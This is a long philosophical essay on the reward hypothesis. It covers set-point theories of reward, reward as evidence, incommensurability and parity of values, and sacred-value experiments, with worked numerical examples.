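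A refusal to enter the machine is not conclusive. The woman might not trust it, or might be attached to the life she has. She might also have learned from past signals to value writing and friendship but nothing about tanks, just as a rat attaches no value to a lever it has never pressed. This last explanation works if she relies on stored values, but not if she believes what she hears about the machine and plans by predicting her future signals, because she would then predict more of them in the tank. Her refusal is therefore evidence that past signals may have shaped her goals without being what she now aims at.

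The example doesn't refute the modelling claim, because a designer can attach reward to events instead of feelings. Plugging in is an event in the woman's history, so a reward can include a large penalty for it. The case is harder if somebody plugs her in while she sleeps, since she could then observe exactly what she would have observed in a real life. No reward computed from her observations could distinguish the two lives in that case. Her sister, standing beside the tank, could still rank them, so a reward based on the sister's observations could express the preference for a real life.

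### Distance from a set point

Another answer starts from the body's needs. A set point is a level that the body tries to maintain, as a thermostat maintains a temperature. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the basic rewards as outcomes that fulfil physiological needs. In Juechems and Summerfield's account of the theory, an animal's reward is the amount by which an action brings it closer to its set points. With two needs, one way to measure the distance is

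δ = √(food shortfall² + water shortfall²)

and the reward is the distance before the action minus the distance after it.

Suppose an animal is short of 3 units of food and 4 units of water, so its distance is 5. The table shows what happens if it takes five drinks of one unit each and doesn't eat.

| Drink | Water shortfall afterwards | Distance afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
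| Second | 2 | 3.61 | 0.64 |
| Third | 1 | 3.16 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Fifth | 1 unit too much | 3.16 | −0.16 |

At the start, a unit of food would have brought a reward of 0.53, so the animal is right to drink first. After two drinks, a unit of food would bring 0.78 and a third drink 0.44, so it should now eat. Nobody had to specify how rewarding water is, because its reward follows from the animal's condition. The falling rewards for drinking are an example of what economists call diminishing marginal utility, in which each further unit of a good adds less benefit than the one before. They fall here because the animal is still hungry. If it had needed no food, each of the first four drinks would have brought a reward of 1.

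Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking such rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. The formula for the return shows why discounting matters to this result. If δ₀ is the distance at the start, δ₁ the distance after one step, and so on, then adding up the discounted rewards gives

G = δ₀ − (1 − γ)(δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ + …)

The animal can't change δ₀, so when γ is less than 1 it maximises its return by keeping the later distances small. If γ were 1, all the distances except the first and last would cancel out. Starving for a week then wouldn't lower the animal's return, provided it was well fed at the end.

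The set-point theory is an account of where reward comes from, and it is compatible with the reward hypothesis. Juechems and Summerfield present it as an alternative to the idea that animals maximise reward, because the animal is trying to reach a state. But the reward in the table is a single number equal to the change in a utility, where the utility is minus the distance to the set point. Bowling and colleagues turn a utility into a reward in the same way. The reward is also Markov if the agent's situation includes its hunger and thirst.

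Its main difficulty is that animals also seek things that don't bring them closer to a set point. They go on eating after an experimenter has put food into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink sweet water that has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, as when a person who is full takes another bite of dessert. One could add the pleasure of sweetness to the reward, but the reward would then no longer depend only on distance from the set point. Alternatively, sweetness may normally be a sign of calories, in which case the sweetener misleads the animal.

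### Goals that people set themselves

To explain goals that hunger doesn't, such as becoming a lawyer, Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn set points for things like financial stability, health and moral worth. A school student who wanted to maximise reward over her whole career would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. But if she first decides to become a lawyer, she can look for actions that bring her closer to that goal, such as studying tonight instead of seeing friends.

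Some behaviour fits this account well. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of taxi drivers who tended to work until they had earned a fixed amount, then went home even when customers were plentiful. Drivers trying to earn as much as possible for their effort would work longer on good days and stop early on bad ones.

Their own experiment is harder to interpret. Participants filled a virtual zoo by choosing between offers of lions and elephants, and were paid according to how many they had of whichever animal was scarcer. They gave about equal weight to the size of the offers and to the imbalance in the zoo, as if they were trying to reach a balanced state. But the payment rule also gave a person who cared only about money a reason to balance the zoo. In a zoo with two lions and six elephants, another lion earned one more unit, while another elephant earned nothing. Juechems and Summerfield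 acknowledge that converting both animals into money limits what the study can show.

De Font-Reaulx calls their theory a "goal-based view" and cites Molinaro and Collins as taking the same approach. On this view, reward is achieving whatever a person wants for its own sake, such as proving a mathematical conjecture or seeing her children flourish. The view easily explains why she would refuse to enter the experience machine, where she would only seem to have achieved these things.

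But people learn most of these goals, and learning requires an objective. If the student learned to want a legal career because she expected reward from it, something was already rewarding to her before she had that goal. If reward is always progress towards a goal, that earlier reward depended on an earlier goal, which also has to be explained. Juechems and Summerfield concede that their argument becomes circular here. They suggest that simple needs lead to more complex goals, that friends and advertisers supply others, and that the choice is probably partly arbitrary, but they say they do not know how people arrive at their goals.

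Treating innate needs as the reward would stop the regress, but the law might then become just a means of getting food again. Rigoli argues that a means can become an end. He describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue predicted sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a chemical that made the rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become rewarding in itself. In his account, the brain first learns to value the cue as a predictor and later treats that stored value as a reward when making decisions.

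Rigoli adds that people can adopt ends by copying those of others. They might also generalise from several concrete ends to an abstract one, though he describes this idea as speculative. For example, a man who has come to value religious services, traditional clothes and obedience to his parents might infer that he values tradition, and then follow it in new situations.

The rats may also have been relying on an outdated prediction. This explanation is supported by the fact that such cues gradually lose their power if they keep appearing without any innate reward. For people, the two explanations become easier to distinguish over time. If a lawyer who entered the profession for the money wins the lottery and is back at her desk the next day, she may not have adjusted yet. If she is still there ten years later and says that anything else would bore her, it is more plausible that she has come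 to value the work for its own sake.

If Rigoli is right, we can stop the regress without saying that she practises law in order to eat. But we can no longer assume that she has maximised one unchanging reward throughout her life, because she would have given up the law for a better salary when she was twenty, but not when she was fifty.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx proposes that people learn from the brain's reward signal but aim at a hidden quantity, which he calls "basic value". The signal is only evidence about basic value. He compares it to the image on the retina, which the brain uses as evidence to estimate how far away an object is.

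Imagine a woman tasting an unfamiliar stew, which has a basic value of 10 if it is nourishing and 0 if it isn't. She starts by thinking that the two are equally likely, so she expects a value of 5. Suppose the stew produces a pleasant signal with a probability of 80% if it is nourishing and 20% if it isn't. If she gets the signal, the probability that the stew is nourishing rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

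and the value she expects rises to 8. If the cook then admits to using a flavouring that makes any stew taste good, the signal is as likely either way. The probability goes back to 50%, and the value she expects goes back to 5.

A button that stimulates her brain's reward system works like the flavouring. It produces the signal regardless of the basic value of her situation, so the signal is no longer evidence of anything good. In this theory, she has no reason to press the button, because doing so would amount to deceiving herself about the thing she wants.

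The theory also avoids the regress. When the student decides on the law, she keeps the same target but has come to believe that a legal career has a lot of basic value. The career isn't merely a means to food, since she estimates the basic value of each in the same way. She can revise these estimates by thinking. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, although its taste hasn't changed.

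The protection against wireheading depends on this ability to reflect. De Font-Reaulx also considers an agent that uses the ordinary temporal-difference rule and treats each signal as if it were basic value. Its estimates end up right if the signals are correct on average, but not if they are systematically wrong, as when healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar. If such an agent tried the button, it would come to value it highly. People seem to have both kinds of learning, which would explain how a person can know that scrolling is a waste of time and still be unable to put down her phone.

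The hardest question for the theory is what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as the quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man called Kurt who always aims at holiness. We can explain Kurt's behaviour by saying that he estimates how holy things are, even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx says it is a further question whether anything makes such estimates accurate. But the theory assumes that some signals are misleading, and it is hard to see what they could mislead Kurt about if there are no facts about holiness. The theory is also difficult to test, because researchers can look for a signal in the brain but would probably have to infer basic value itself from people's choices.

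The theory also changes the reward hypothesis, which Sutton states in terms of a "received" signal. An agent of this kind still maximises a single number, but it receives only evidence about that number.

### Values in the way people divide up possibilities

Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that even a complete list of a person's rewards might leave out some of her values. Before an agent can estimate how good its options are, it has to divide the world into a manageable number of situations and actions. Aronowitz imagines a woman called Masha who grew up following Jewish law, which separates meat from dairy, and later became an atheist. She now rejects the rule and feels nothing when she breaks it. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", where someone else might ask "spicy or not?", and the question affects what she eats.

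One explanation is that such divisions only reflect what a person values. Aronowitz illustrates this with machines for a hedge maze. A machine that has to find its way out needs a floor plan, one that trims the hedges needs their heights, and one that clears the paths needs the weight of each obstacle. We could guess each machine's goal from its map, but only because its designer chose the map to suit its reward.

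In people, the divisions also have other sources. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction. This matches their language, which tends to use a new verb for each change of direction, while German uses one verb for the whole movement. Masha's division comes from her past. Since a person's current rewards don't determine how she divides up the world, Aronowitz concludes that the divisions are themselves part of what she values.

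Another of her examples is Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. He is buying windows, and the numbers might be as follows.

| Window | Birds killed in a year |
|---|---|
| Double pane, visible coating | 1 |
| Double pane, transparent coating | 7 |
| Single pane, visible coating | 2 |
| Single pane, transparent coating | 8 |

If Hamza sorts the windows by the number of panes, he will choose a double pane, which kills an average of 4 birds, compared with 5 for a single pane. If he sorts them by coating, he will choose a window with a visible coating, which kills an average of 1.5. What counts as reward for him is the same in both cases. Aronowitz says that if he consistently ignores the distinctions that matter to birds, he is ambivalent about birds, because he cares about them when he compares his options but not when he decides what to compare.

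We could also say that Hamza cares about birds but thinks carelessly, which seems the better description if he changes his order as soon as someone mentions coatings. Aronowitz's view is more convincing when the division resists correction, or when it is the better guide to what matters. In her example, Zaid has no interest in birds but spends so much time with his bird-loving brother that he begins to notice what is good and bad for birds. On her view, he now has some reason to start caring about them, which he would not have if all his values lay in his rewards. She admits she isn't sure whether this verdict is intuitive.

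A modeller could still find a reward that fits what Masha eats for lunch, perhaps with a small bonus for keeping meat and dairy apart. But her example counts against equating a person's values with the rewards in her brain, even if reinforcement learning describes the brain perfectly.

### How much of the mind evaluates?

Haas assumes only that the mind somehow assigns rewards unconsciously, and she does not choose between these theories of where they come from. She asks how much of the mind depends on these rewards, distinguishing a weaker thesis from a stronger one, and holds only the weaker one.

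According to the weaker thesis, evaluating things as better or worse is one of the mind's fundamental activities, alongside representing how things are. These evaluations help the mind select what to look at, attend to, remember and do. Some of Haas's evidence comes from binocular rivalry, which occurs when each eye sees a different picture and the person's experience switches between the two. People tend to see a picture associated with reward first, or for longer. When one picture is associated with punishment, they tend to see the other. She argues that a mind that only tried to work out what was in front of it would have no reason to favour the rewarded picture.

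She also cites studies of how well people remember to do things later. People do better when they expect money for it, and people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's reward system, tend to do worse. The second finding is weaker evidence because the disease has many other effects.

The stronger thesis has two versions. The first is that evaluation guides every selection the mind makes. Haas thinks that a single counterexample would refute this, and that evolution probably produced some abilities that don't depend on evaluation in any interesting way. The second is that evaluation comes first, so that we have the memories and beliefs we do because of our assessments of better and worse. For instance, the function of remembering a party might be to store whatever will be useful at the next one, rather than to record what happened. Haas finds this version worth exploring but says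 we lack the evidence to accept it.

The weaker thesis supports the descriptive claim less than it may seem to. In Haas's account, the value of something depends on the person's goal at the time, so coffee is good for someone starting work and bad for someone who wants to sleep. A mind could constantly evaluate things in this way without ever adding up its evaluations into one lifelong total.

### Is survival something to maximise?

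Hamidi and Deacon object to all accounts on which living things maximise a reward. They argue that an organism's ultimate goal is to survive long enough to reproduce, and that this is a test to pass rather than a quantity to increase. Organisms as different as grass and grasshoppers pass it, and there is no fact about which of the two is better. They conclude that the goal violates completeness, the axiom that any two outcomes are comparable, and that no single reward can represent it.

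This conclusion doesn't follow. A reward of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying represents a pass-or-fail test. It ranks all ways of surviving as equally good, and completeness allows such ties. The axiom also concerns the preferences of a single agent, and a grasshopper doesn't have to choose between its own life and the life of grass.

Maximising such a reward can even make an animal behave as if survival were a threshold. Consider a bird at dusk that needs 10 seeds to live through a cold night. One bush offers 8 seeds for certain, and another offers an even chance of 12 or 2. The second bush offers fewer seeds on average, but it gives the bird a 50% chance of surviving, while the first gives it none. On a mild night, when the bird needs only 6 seeds, it should choose the first. Juechems and Summerfield report that birds take more risks with food at dusk when they need energy for a cold night.

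Hamidi and Deacon also argue from the body's separate needs. They concede that a fixed formula can combine these needs into one number, but object that variables such as body temperature have lethal limits, so a drive works more like a constraint to satisfy than a term in a sum. Heylighen similarly draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who saw achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within limits. Heylighen adds that these variables can combine in so many ways that nobody could write down a complete utility function.

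The concession covers more of this than Hamidi and Deacon allow. A fixed formula can ignore small temperature changes around the set point and impose an enormous penalty near the lethal limit. Nobody could write out the full formula, which is a serious problem for engineers but doesn't show that no formula exists. The only limits a fixed formula can't capture are those like the café owner's limit on expected noise. For an animal, the equivalent would be a rule to gather as much food as possible while keeping the risk of death below 1%.

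Lethal limits don't show that animals follow such a rule. The temperature at which a bird dies is a fact about its body and doesn't determine how much risk of death it will accept. An experiment might show whether a bird follows the rule. Suppose one bush is safe but has few seeds, and another has many seeds but carries a 2% risk of death from a hawk. A bird that limits its risk to 1% would visit the dangerous bush on half of its trips, chosen at random, and would not go more often even if that bush had ten times as many seeds. A bird that weighs food against danger would go more often as the number of seeds increased. People often behave like the second bird. A mountaineer may accept a 1% risk of death to climb a famous peak but refuse the same risk on a hill near her home.

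## Can everything people value be ranked on one scale?

A mountaineer who accepts a 1% risk of death to climb a famous peak has weighed two very different things against each other. A single reward can express her goals only if they settle every comparison of this kind, including one between a year of expeditions and a year with her children. Many philosophers believe that some comparisons have no answer, which would violate the completeness axiom. Their arguments draw on two ideas that people often confuse.

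### No common unit, or no ranking

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the first idea to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is longer. Similarly, a woman may be sure that her closest friendship matters more than her stamp collection, even though calling it three times as valuable makes no sense to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* instead uses "incommensurable" for options that are incomparable in the sense defined here.

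In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues hold that a scalar reward rules out both incomparability and incommensurability. They suggest that happiness and justice might be incomparable, and that a walk on the beach and a breakfast might be incommensurable, with no common "currency". They derive this from completeness, the assumption that any two options can be ranked, but completeness alone rules out only incomparability. For example, an ambulance dispatcher who always puts lives before fuel can rank every pair of options without any rate of exchange between lives and fuel.

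The common unit comes from the other axioms, by way of break-even gambles. Suppose a woman is indifferent between keeping her life as it is and taking a gamble with a 95% chance of a promotion and a 5% chance of losing a friend. If the promotion is worth 1 to her and the loss of the friend costs x, then

0.95 × 1 = 0.05x, so x = 19

Her preferences between gambles define a unit, so she didn't need one beforehand. Giving friendship and promotion numbers on the same scale doesn't imply that they are amounts of a single thing, such as pleasure. A single reward can therefore represent many kinds of value, provided that her preferences determine how much of one she would trade for another.

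Chang adds that options can only be compared in a particular respect. Two careers may be easy to compare for financial security but hard to compare for happiness. When people ask which career is better overall, the respect they have in mind may be just a list of everything that matters in a career.

### Two careers and a small improvement

The best-known argument for incomparability uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. It has four steps:

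1. Neither career seems better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.
4. So the original careers were not equally good.

The last step follows because anything better than one of two equally good things must also be better than the other. Four quarters are worth the same as a dollar bill, so four quarters and a penny are worth more than the bill. If the careers had been equal in this way, adding $1,000 to one would have made it better than the other.

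We may be unable to rank two careers only because we don't know which is better. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) gives a case in which ignorance is a less plausible explanation. Someone tastes a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. The coffee's taste might fade from memory before she tries the tea, but the same pattern of judgments can arise when she compares two dresses side by side.

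This reply works better for matters of taste than for careers, so Chang gives a second version of the argument that doesn't rely on judging any particular pair. In it, the legal career is clearly worse than the musical one at a salary of $20,000 and clearly better at $2 million. If one dollar can never turn the legal career from worse to better, it must be neither at some salary in between. The careers can't be equal at that salary either. If they were, 50 cents more would make the legal career better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would turn it from worse to better.

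### Incomparable or on a par?

Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable. Chang accepts that neither is better and that they are not equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She thinks two things can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par".

Chang's argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative either. She imagines a long line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect, which begins with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang claims that a small change in one respect can't make comparable people incomparable. Applying this claim to each sculptor in turn, from Talentlessi back up to Michelangelo, she concludes that Mozart is comparable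 with Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "is comparable with" is vague. If so, the argument may go wrong in the same way as one that removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time and concludes that a single grain is a heap.

The reward hypothesis faces the same difficulty whichever of them is right. A reward gives each option a number, so it ranks one of any two options higher or ranks them equally. Chang says that without the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, it is unclear how standard utility functions could model rational preferences.

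However, facts about value are not the same as a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Wlodek Rabinowicz that two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On this view, a woman who loves the clarinet may prefer a career in music and her brother may prefer one in law, without either making a mistake. Each could have complete preferences that a reward could express, even though the careers themselves are not ranked. Chang's example of coffee and tea is a more direct counterexample to the modelling claim, because it concerns one person's tastes.

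### Different ways of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. A mother's love for her child differs in kind from what she feels about a beach holiday. Chang reports that Anderson and others think that if one unit measured the value of both the child and the holiday, the mother's attitudes to losing them should differ only in quantity, and her emotional life would have to be "flattened".

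A reward doesn't require this. A very high number for the child's safety and a low one for the holiday could represent what the mother would choose without describing how she feels about either. Anderson's point is a better objection to the stronger descriptive claim that valuing something means assigning it an amount of reward.

She also argues that some comparisons have no correct answer because nobody has a good reason to make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three kinds of case. Ranking every work of art would be boring and pointless. On a free Sunday, it makes sense to choose what to do on a whim. And if a man could save his dying mother only by giving up a friendship, he should think about what he owes to each of them rather than which has more value overall.

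Chang replies that people sometimes have to make such comparisons. For example, a museum short of money may have to decide which painting to sell. She thinks whims settle only a small range of choices. She also argues that Anderson's third case wrongly assumes that comparable things must share some value.

Raz makes the related claim that refusing to treat companionship as comparable with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. A man offered a large sum to leave his wife for a month, for example, is likely to be indignant. Someone who takes the money is not necessarily acting against reason, but has chosen a different kind of life.

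Chang points out that if friendship and money were incomparable, neither would be better than the other. Yet people who would never sell a friend would gladly give up money to keep one. This suggests friendship is much better than money, at least up to some very large sum. She adds that even human life doesn't come first in every decision. A doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day may reasonably work 16 and spend some of the remaining time on a good meal.

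### Trade-offs that people refuse to consider

Psychologists have studied the indignation Raz describes. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to trade it for ordinary goods.

In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 with consistent libertarian, conservative, liberal or Marxist views. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and nine controversial ones, including votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. The researchers combined ratings of anger, condemnation and willingness to punish into an outrage score, which averaged 4.48 for the controversial purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. The libertarians showed hardly any outrage,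 though there were only 12 of them.

The students also said how willing they were to help a campaign against the sale of adoption rights. Among liberals and conservatives, willingness averaged about 4.4 out of 7 if the question came before the list of purchases, and about 5.6 if it came after. Just thinking about such trades seems to have made them want to reaffirm their values.

The second experiment varied how long a decision took. The 228 participants each read about Robert, a hospital director. In some versions, he could pay for a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or spend the $1 million on equipment and salaries. In others, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. The table shows the average outrage at his decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

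| What Robert does | Quickly | After long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the boy instead of keeping the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves one boy instead of the other | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert when he agonised over choosing between two lives, but worse of him when he agonised over choosing between a boy's life and a sum of money, even if he saved the boy in the end.

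The participants clearly ranked saving the boy above keeping the money, so these results are not evidence that people find life and money incomparable. They objected to making the comparison at all, or at least to taking it seriously. A reward could also reflect that objection by penalising hesitation, as long as the history includes how long Robert took. The experiments do support Raz and Anderson's claim that people can regard the act of comparing as a failure of commitment. But the participants were judging somebody else's imaginary decision, and promising to join a campaign required no sacrifice from them.

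*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept such a trade once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For instance, they might accept Robert's decision to keep the money if he said that the new equipment would save other children. Their ranking need not have changed if this tells them something new about the consequences. But if only the wording is new, their approval depends on how someone describes the options, which a fixed ranking of histories can't explain.

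### Is "better" just vague?

John Broome and several other philosophers think that hard comparisons are cases of vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. The phrase "a better career" may have borderline cases too. On this view, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one.

Suppose there are two equally good ways to make "better" precise, and one gives more weight to income. Both versions of the legal career are better than the musical career if we use that one, but neither is if we use the other. The third step of the small-improvement argument is then neither true nor false, so we can't use it to prove that the careers are incomparable.

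Broome also argues that where comparisons are vague, options cannot be incomparable. His argument relies on a disputed principle about comparative words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution because several philosophers have published counterexamples. Other defenders of the vagueness view argue that it is simpler. Everybody already accepts that words can be vague, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, we don't need incomparability or a fourth relation.

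Chang concedes that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule out vagueness. But she thinks hard comparisons differ from borderline cases of baldness because stipulating an answer doesn't settle them. Once we decide to count a borderline man as bald, there is nothing further to find out, whereas a woman torn between two careers can decide to call the legal career "better" and still not know which to choose.

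If "better" is vague, completeness would still hold, but this would complicate the claim that a single reward can model the woman's values. For each precise meaning of "better", there may be a reward that matches her ranking, but no single reward matches it for all of them.

### Do choices reveal a ranking?

Someone who can't rank two careers will still end up in one of them or in neither. Many economists infer people's rankings from their choices, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices may contradict their claims about sacred values. A hospital director may call life priceless, but if he refuses to spend $5 million to save one more patient, he apparently does put a limit on what a life is worth.

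We can't tell from a single choice whether someone likes two things equally or can't rank them. Slightly improving one option could help. Someone who likes coffee and tea equally will take whichever comes with a free biscuit. Someone who can't rank them might choose coffee over tea with a biscuit on Monday, and plain tea over coffee on Tuesday. If every choice revealed a ranking, plain tea would be at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as tea with a biscuit. Plain tea would then be at least as good as tea with a biscuit, but she always prefers to have the biscuit. An economist could say her tastes changed overnight, but then we can't use Monday's choice to infer how she ranks the drinks on Tuesday.

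People can also have good reasons for a choice without ranking the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule from Amartya Sen, who holds that a choice is justified if no other option is better. By this rule, the woman may choose either law or the clarinet. Chang disagrees. She thinks a justified choice needs some positive comparison between the options, so if the two careers were incomparable, no choice between them would be justified. Being on a par counts as a comparison, so if the careers are on a par, the woman may be justified in choosing either.

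### A sequence of losing trades

Sen's rule seems to allow a person to lose money for nothing. Suppose a woman has an offer of a legal career with a $1,000 signing bonus. She considers a musical career neither better nor worse than the legal career, with or without the bonus. Someone then offers her three trades.

| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Why the rule allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law with the bonus | Music | Neither is better |
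| 2 | Music | Law without the bonus | Neither is better |
| 3 | Law without the bonus, and $500 | Law with the bonus | The bonus is worth more than the fee |

She now has what she started with, minus $500, and the trader could begin again. A person with complete and transitive preferences would not make both trades. If she thought music at least as good as the law with the bonus, she would think it better than the law without the bonus, so she would refuse the second trade.

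The argument is weaker than the similar one against circular preferences. Someone with circular preferences likes each new option better than the last, so she has a reason to make every trade. The woman with the careers has no reason to make the first two trades and could refuse them. A critic can answer that a theory of rational choice shouldn't even permit a series of trades certain to leave her worse off.

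One response is that nobody who understood what makes a career worthwhile would keep switching between two careers, since success in either requires commitment. This is reasonable for careers, but it doesn't apply to vouchers for coffee and tea.

Broome offers a more general answer, that a woman who gives up the law for music has also settled how music compares with anything worse than the law she gave up. This suggests a rule, that she should never accept an option worse than one she has already given up. So once she has traded the law with the bonus for music, she must refuse to trade music for the law without it. If she always follows the rule, and counts any fees as part of each option, she can't end up with something worse than she had before. Broome does allow her to change her mind if she disowns her earlier decision. She may then lose money, but only in the way that anyone can by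 changing their mind.

Chang reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing to it. A woman who has committed to music, for example, has a reason to turn down law the next time she has the choice.

Broome's answer requires the woman to remember her past choices, because they limit what she may choose now. Suppose another woman with the same preferences has always been a musician and has never given up a legal career. She may accept the plain legal career that the first woman has to refuse, although their present situations are identical. As the first woman makes more choices, she increasingly acts as if she had a ranking. An observer could fit a reward to her behaviour, but it would depend partly on the order of the offers, as well as on what she valued at the outset.

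Even if the rule failed, the argument from losing trades would show only that people ought to have complete preferences, not that they do, so it can't support the descriptive claim. It supports the modelling claim only if preferences that expose someone to such losses don't count as a goal.

### Several utilities instead of one

Utility theory can also be developed without the completeness axiom. Robert Aumann did this in 1962, partly because completeness is such a hard requirement for a person's preferences to meet. *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (Schoenfield, 2014) describes one way to represent incomplete preferences, using a set of utility functions. One option is better than another if every function in the set gives it a higher value, and the two are equal if every function gives them the same value. If some functions give one option a higher value and others give the other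 a higher value, the options are on a par.

Suppose the first utility gives more weight to security and the second to artistic fulfilment.

| Career | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 3 |
| Law with a higher salary | 7 | 4 |
| Music | 4 | 8 |

Both utilities rank the better-paid legal career above the lower-paid one, but one ranks music above both legal careers and the other ranks it below both. The two utilities in the table therefore reproduce the small-improvement case, which no single utility can do.

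A simpler idea is to give each career a range of values and call one career better only if its whole range is higher. If law ranges from 5 to 8 and music from 4 to 9, neither is better. But a small pay rise might move law's range only to 5.1 to 8.1. That overlaps with the old range, so the same legal career would not count as better with the higher pay. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues more generally that ranges can't represent options that are on a par.

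With a set of utilities, the woman can still rule out the lower-paid legal career, because the same career with better pay beats it, but she can't rank the two careers that remain. A learning program would have a similar difficulty. Changing from the lower-paid legal career to music loses 2 on the first utility and gains 5 on the second, so the program has no single error to determine whether it should make that change more likely. Adding more utilities can only make this worse, because each new one can disagree with the others. For example, a utility that treated extra pay as corrupting would leave even the two legal careers unranked.

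Averaging the utilities would settle the choice, but the average is itself a single utility, so using it assumes completeness again. The average also depends on arbitrary units. Music has the highest average in the table, at 6. Doubling every number in the first column doesn't change how that utility ranks the options, but it raises the average for the better-paid legal career to 9 and the average for music to only 8.

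Schoenfield finds a further problem when the outcomes are uncertain. A donor has to deliver cash to either a free-meals programme or a school arts programme, and the two outcomes are on a par. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but she has forgotten which is which and thinks either arrangement equally likely. She then notices a traveller with a heavy suitcase, to whom she could give a lift if she drove east.

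Suppose one utility gives the meals 10 and the arts 6, the other gives the meals 6 and the arts 10, and the lift adds 1 to either. By both utilities, the expected value of driving east is

(0.5 × 11) + (0.5 × 7) = 9

and that of driving west is 8. Since all the utilities agree, the usual rule requires her to drive east. But she also knows that the result of driving east won't be better than the result of driving west. If the meals office is to the east, she will fund the meals and give the lift instead of funding the arts, and those outcomes are on a par. If the arts office is to the east, the same is true with the programmes reversed. Schoenfield argues that a rule of choice shouldn't require an action that is certain not to bring about anything better, and so rejects the rule that she must do whatever all the utilities favour.

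The philosopher Caspar Hare considers the same kind of case and thinks one should take the extra benefit. His verdict fits the axioms other than completeness. Driving east and driving west give the same chances of funding each programme, but driving east also provides a lift, whichever programme is funded. By independence, improving one of the possible outcomes improves the whole gamble, and improving the other improves it again. The donor would therefore have to give up more than completeness to agree with Schoenfield.

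If she agrees with Hare, she can keep the rule, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose she remembers which office is which as she starts the car. She now knows more than she did a minute ago, but she can no longer use the rule to decide which way to drive, because the utilities rank the two outcomes differently.

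## Should reward maximisation guide the decisions of people and groups?

In Toronto in June 2023, Sutton and Haas discussed how people make moral decisions and then how they should make them. According to the student newspaper The Varsity, Sutton said that good and evil "are about the sum of upcoming reward". He described moral decisions as hedonism, but said that value functions make it "hedonism with foresight". Haas said that moral cognition is full of errors and that the reward hypothesis should not completely guide a theory of ethics, although it can help explain why people see something as right or wrong.

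Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. A short-sighted hedonist orders another drink whenever he would enjoy one, while a far-sighted hedonist predicts the hangover and stops after two. Sutton's remark was brief, and he may not have meant it as a complete theory of ethics.

### Whose reward?

Suppose a thief steals a bicycle and nobody catches him. His own upcoming reward rises by 5 and the owner's falls by 20, so their total falls by 15. Sutton's remark doesn't specify whether the thief's reward or the total determines if the theft is good or evil.

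An agent in reinforcement learning maximises its own reward, and by that standard the theft was good. The theft was bad if everyone's reward counts, which is a view close to utilitarianism. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) compares reinforcement learners with hedonistic act utilitarians, who judge each act by the pleasure and pain it produces. It suggests that AI researchers look at how philosophers have dealt with that theory's problems, for instance by constraining what an agent may do. But the reward hypothesis doesn't imply that other people's rewards matter as much as one's own, so a utilitarian has to argue for that separately.

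A hedonist must also assume that reward is pleasure. If reward is instead a signal in the brain, a far-sighted maximiser has reason to choose wireheading, because brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life, as *AI Alignment and Human Reward* notes.

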